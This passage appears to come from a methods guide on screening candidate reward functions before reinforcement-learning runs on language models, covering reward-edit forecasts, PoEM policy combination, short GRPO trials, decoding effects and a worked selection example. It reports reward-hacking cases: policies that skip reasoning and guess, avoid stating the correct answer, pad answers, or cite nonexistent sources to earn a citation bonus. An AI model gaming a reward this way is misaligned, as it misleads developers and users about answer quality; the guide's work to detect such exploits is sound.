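| New reward | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Variant that pays less for headers and more for list markers | +0.010 | −0.220 |
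| Variant that pays more for headers and less for list markers | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| Replacement trained on 80,000 comparisons (Qwen) | +0.071 | +0.273 |
| Replacement trained on 20,000 comparisons (Llama) | +0.036 | +0.068 |

The first variant had the best early result of the six and the worst late one. The three replacements kept their order, but a random guess would order three items correctly one time in six. The early differences between the variants were also tiny, and the order of edits that barely affect quality at first may be harder to forecast.

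The researchers found that policies moved furthest from their starting point when the reward function gave less credit for headers, which were already common. They then tested equal increases and decreases in the credit for formatting. The policy again moved further after a decrease, but its quality didn't fall correspondingly, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown.

A method can forecast the gap well but forecast quality poorly. Across 13 earlier changes to the reward, the forecast order correlated with the outcome at 0.91 to 0.99 for the gap, but only 0.28 to 0.51 for the gold reward. The gap can shrink because the training reward falls, even if the answers get no better.

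Before the follow-up runs, the researchers wrote down numerical criteria for 19 hypotheses. Nine held, four held in part and six failed. Some of the most relevant are:

| Criterion fixed in advance | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of directions correct for the replacements | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| At least 50% of the change explained for the replacements, with the earlier κ | 66% | Yes |
| Spearman's correlation of at least 0.5 for the gap early in training, with GRPO | 0.89 | Yes |
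| Spearman's correlation of at least 0.5 for the gap and the gold reward at steps 160–200, with equal reward spread | −0.60 for the gap | No |
| Headers rise by at most 1.5 times the forecast for every replacement | 3.49 times for Llama | No |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard for six reward models, since a random order would reach it about 15% of the time. The fourth row is still informative because the result fell far below even that standard.

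The reported training runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours in total, with each 200-step run in the first test taking about 14. Sampling, scoring and training all the reward models took less than 100 GPU-hours, so a forecast takes little enough compute to run on every candidate. A developer using GRPO should first divide each reward's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt. Developers should also recompute the covariance at a checkpoint, because the incentives can change during training. In the test with equal increases and decreases, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled by step 400 with a strong drift penalty and had changed sign with a weaker one.

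### Combining policies that already exist

A covariance forecasts only the features that someone thought to measure. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead approximates the whole policy that a new reward would produce, by combining policies trained from the same initial model on other rewards. A developer can then read the approximation's outputs before training on the new reward.

The simplest case is a new reward that is a weighted sum of the old ones, r = α₁r₁ + … + αₙrₙ. The combination then follows in three steps:

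1. As before, the ideal policy for an old reward rₖ under a drift penalty is πₖ = π₀ exp(rₖ/β)/Zₖ, where the rescaling factor Zₖ depends only on the prompt. Rearranging gives exp(rₖ/β) = Zₖ × πₖ/π₀.
2. The ideal policy for the new reward is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), which equals π₀ × exp(r₁/β)^α₁ × … × exp(rₙ/β)^αₙ.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives a policy proportional to π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^α₁ × … × (πₙ/π₀)^αₙ. The Z terms disappear because they are the same for every output to a prompt.

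Suppose training on correctness multiplied the odds of a long answer against a short one by 9, and training on brevity divided them by 4. Training on the average of the two rewards would then multiply the odds by √9 × √(1/4) = 1.5.

If the weights are unknown, Hamidieh and colleagues estimate them from a sample of outputs. They score the outputs with the new reward, subtract each prompt's mean, and regress the result on the old rewards' scores or on the log-ratios log(πₖ/π₀) of the old policies. About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough. To generate text, they apply the formula one token at a time, which only approximates applying it to whole outputs.

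Most new rewards are not sums of old ones, but the method can still work if a new reward's policy is close to a combination of the old policies. Hamidieh and colleagues found signs that this is common. They trained 20 policies on 20 simple rules, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. The policies' log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did (the low-rank observation). With ten public reward models, nine policies' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, while the nine rewards explained 50% of the variation in the tenth reward. But the 88% comes from a fit to the tenth policy, which a developer won't have before training.

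The predictions were good for weighted sums. Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies on three mixtures of correctness and length in mathematics, and the combined policy came within 1.3 points of the trained policies' accuracy and 15 tokens of their average length. Across 32 mixtures of the simple rules with GRPO, the gain in reward from the combined policy with estimated weights differed from the trained policy's gain by a median of 28%. A second training run with a different seed differed by 12%, so the prediction was useful but less accurate than a repeat run.

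For rewards outside the existing set, the best guide is coverage, which is the share of variation in the new reward's scores that the old policies' log-ratios explain on fresh prompts. Each figure here is a median over rewards that Hamidieh and colleagues left out in turn:

| Existing policies | Gain recovered, higher coverage | Gain recovered, lower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on simple rules | 55% | 22% |
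| DPO on simple rules | 69% | 29% |
| PPO on ten reward models | 60% | 43% |

Low coverage is the clearest cause of failure. Strengthening the combination helps little in that case, because the existing policies lack the direction in which the new reward would push the policy. Coverage was high for the DPO policies, but for six of nine rewards the combined policy was no closer than the initial policy to the one trained on that reward. A similar gain in reward can therefore come from different behaviour. Coverage is also hard to compare between sets of policies. With four related reward models, it was below 0.12, but the combination still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

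The most serious gap in screening is that it can miss exploits. An exploit that doesn't appear in the sampled outputs can't affect the weights or the coverage. The length bonus from earlier would look harmless unless one of the old policies had already learned to pad its answers. Hamidieh and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the method predicts such side effects, and their language experiments used models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

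### Short runs as a screen

The most direct test is to train on each candidate for a short time. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) did this in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* for 50 reward functions written by the large language model Kimi K2. They added each candidate to three fixed rewards, two for the output format and one for the correct answer. They then used the total to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 GRPO steps on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

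Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by F1, which here combines answer accuracy with a penalty for outputs that have no readable answer. They generated the candidates in five rounds of ten and showed Kimi K2 the ranking after each round. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. The best candidate reached 0.787, compared with 0.609 for the three fixed rewards alone, and the best combination of five candidates reached 0.795.

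The short runs were very good at identifying candidates that failed badly. One candidate gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and its policy learned to write almost no reasoning and then guess, which reduced F1 to 0.059. Another penalised any reasoning that contained the correct answer, so its policy avoided writing the right number and scored 0.105. Finding these failures took little compute, since each trial ran for less than an hour on one consumer GPU.

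But no one knows whether the order of the good candidates would hold in a longer run. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't test this and left runs of 2,000 steps to future work. They argue that the ranking caused the improvement, because five randomly chosen candidates combined scored only 0.047. However, that was a single draw, and it included the candidate that had scored 0.059 on its own. The result shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination, but not how well a typical random choice would do.

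### Luck, decoding and answer formats

Choosing the best of many candidates favours the lucky ones. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained their best combination with three seeds, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.013. If 50 equally good candidates varied by that much, the top one would beat the average by about 0.03 through luck. The best candidate beat the fixed rewards by 0.178, far too much for luck alone to explain. But the top four candidates scored between 0.779 and 0.787, so their order means very little.

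The study also used the same GSM8K test questions to guide the search, select the winners and compute the final scores, which can make the winners look better than they are. A developer should retrain the finalists with new seeds and evaluate them on questions that were not used in the selection.

The decoding method can also change the verdict. Ahmadi and colleagues evaluated their policies with greedy decoding, but GRPO trains on sampled outputs. An invented question shows how the two can disagree:

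| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 40% | 45% |
| Probability of the most common wrong answer | 35% | 50% |
| Probability of other wrong answers | 25% | 5% |
| Sampled accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Greedy answer | Correct | Wrong |

Training made a correct sample more likely but turned the greedy answer from right to wrong. If this happens on enough questions, the rewards will rank differently under greedy decoding and sampling. The gap between the two methods' results can be large, as it was for the reasoning model in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The main evaluation should use the decoding settings that users will get, with the training settings as a second measurement.

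Measured accuracy also depends on which answer formats the evaluation accepts. In Ahmadi and colleagues' main results, a combination of three candidates had an accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 66.0% for the best combination. When they also accepted answers outside the required tags, the figures were 67.7% and 67.3%, so the original gap was almost entirely due to formatting. They don't report accuracy under the looser rule for the three fixed rewards alone, so part of the improvement over those may also come from better formatting.

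### One decision worked through

Suppose a developer has four candidate reward functions, an older reward model to use as the reference, and an AI judge from a different model family. The numbers in this example are invented, and the thresholds are judgments rather than standards.

- Candidate A is the reference model retrained on more data of the same kind.
- Candidate B is a reward model built on the policy's own base model and trained on comparisons by new annotators.
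- Candidate C is an AI judge that scores each output once against a rubric.
- Candidate D is the reference plus a bonus for citing sources.

The developer runs the checks in order and stops testing a candidate once it fails one. Agreement is Cohen's kappa on pairs of random samples ("Measuring how far two rewards disagree"). The stability row gives the share of rankings that paraphrasing reverses, beyond those that rescoring reverses ("Testing whether a reward agrees with itself"). The variance row gives the share of the spread within prompts that isn't noise ("Checking that the policy can learn from the reward"). The best-of-n rows give the separate judge's average gain in standard deviations ("Searching for bad outputs that score well").

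| Check | Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with the reference | At least 0.30 | 0.72 | **0.22** | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Extra reversals | At most 10% | 6% | | 9% | 7% |
| Stable share of the variance | At least 50% | 90% | | **38%** | 85% |
| Gain at best-of-4 | | 0.30 | | | 0.28 |
| Gain at best-of-16 | | 0.42 | | | 0.25 |
| Gain at best-of-64 | At most 0.10 below the peak | 0.44 | | | **0.09** |

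The developer rejects candidate B because it doesn't agree well enough with the reference. D agrees well with the reference because the policy's ordinary outputs rarely cite anything. But when the developer selects the output that D scores highest out of 64, the selected answers are the ones with the most citations. The developer finds that many of the cited sources don't exist and rejects D too.

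The developer can remedy C's fault by averaging four scores per output. Noise makes up 62% of the variance in C's scores, and averaging cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the stable share to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.155), or 71%. The averaged judge is a new candidate, so the developer repeats the earlier checks, and it passes them. Its best-of-n gains are 0.33, 0.47 and 0.52.

A and the averaged C go on to short runs of 200 steps with three seeds each. The separate judge compares each trained policy with the initial one:

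| Candidate | Win rates for three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57%, 58%, 59% | 58% |
| C, averaged over four scores | 57%, 60%, 63% | 60% |

The two-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8, so the runs don't show which candidate is better. The developer chooses A for the full run because it is cheaper than C, which needs four judge calls for every output in training.

Suppose the reference is suspect, perhaps because its annotators worked quickly and favoured confident answers. A's high agreement with it is then weak evidence for A, since A learned from the same kind of data, and B's failure may be evidence in B's favour. To find out, people label 200 pairs for each candidate, 100 on which it disagrees with the reference and 100 on which it agrees.

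| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the candidate and the reference disagree | 14% | 39% |
| Candidate right when they disagree | 50% | 70% |
| Both right when they agree | 66% | 85% |
| Candidate's accuracy | 64% | 79% |
| Reference's accuracy | 64% | 64% |

B's accuracy is 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.85 = 0.79. The reference was wrong on more than a third of all pairs, and A had inherited most of its errors. The developer returns B to the screen, where it passes the remaining checks with best-of-n gains of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.66 and short-run win rates of 64%, 65% and 66%. The developer then uses B for the full run and keeps C in reserve.

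D stays out in both cases because its rejection was based on the separate judge and on reading its outputs, whereas B's rejection depended entirely on the reference. Labelling 100 disagreements takes little work compared with a training run, so a developer should do it before dropping any candidate for low agreement alone.

### What to write down beforehand

A developer who has seen the results can easily find a reason to keep a favourite candidate. Before scoring anything, the developer should therefore write a plan that records the thresholds, the sample sizes, the treatment of ties, the number of candidates and seeds, the length of the short runs and the decoding settings. The plan should also list which failures allow a repair, as with C, and which rule the candidate out. It can still change for good reasons. The researchers behind the reward-edit forecasts changed their design four times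 after writing their plan, dated each later decision and marked which analyses they had added afterwards.

The plan should name the separate judge and explain why its errors are likely to differ from the reference's. A different base model and different training data both help. In the example, the judge scored the best-of-n outputs and decided between A and B, so a flaw in the judge could have affected both steps. The final evaluation should use people or tests that took no part in the screen.

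The last part of the plan covers the full run. The developer in the example might agree in advance to pause and reconsider if any of these happens:

- The training reward rises while the separate judge's average falls at two evaluations in a row.
- More than 10% of outputs reach the length limit, the cutoff that the forecasting researchers used to set runs aside.
- At a checkpoint, the covariance between the reward and an important feature has doubled or changed sign.
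- The policy has drifted further from its starting point than it did in the short runs, and a fresh sample of its outputs fails one of the original checks.

A full run should take the policy further than a short one, so drift alone is not a reason to stop. But drift means that the screen no longer covers what the policy writes, so the developer should repeat the low-compute checks on new outputs. If these checks fail, the developer can return to the last checkpoint that passed and either repair the reward or switch to the reserve candidate.
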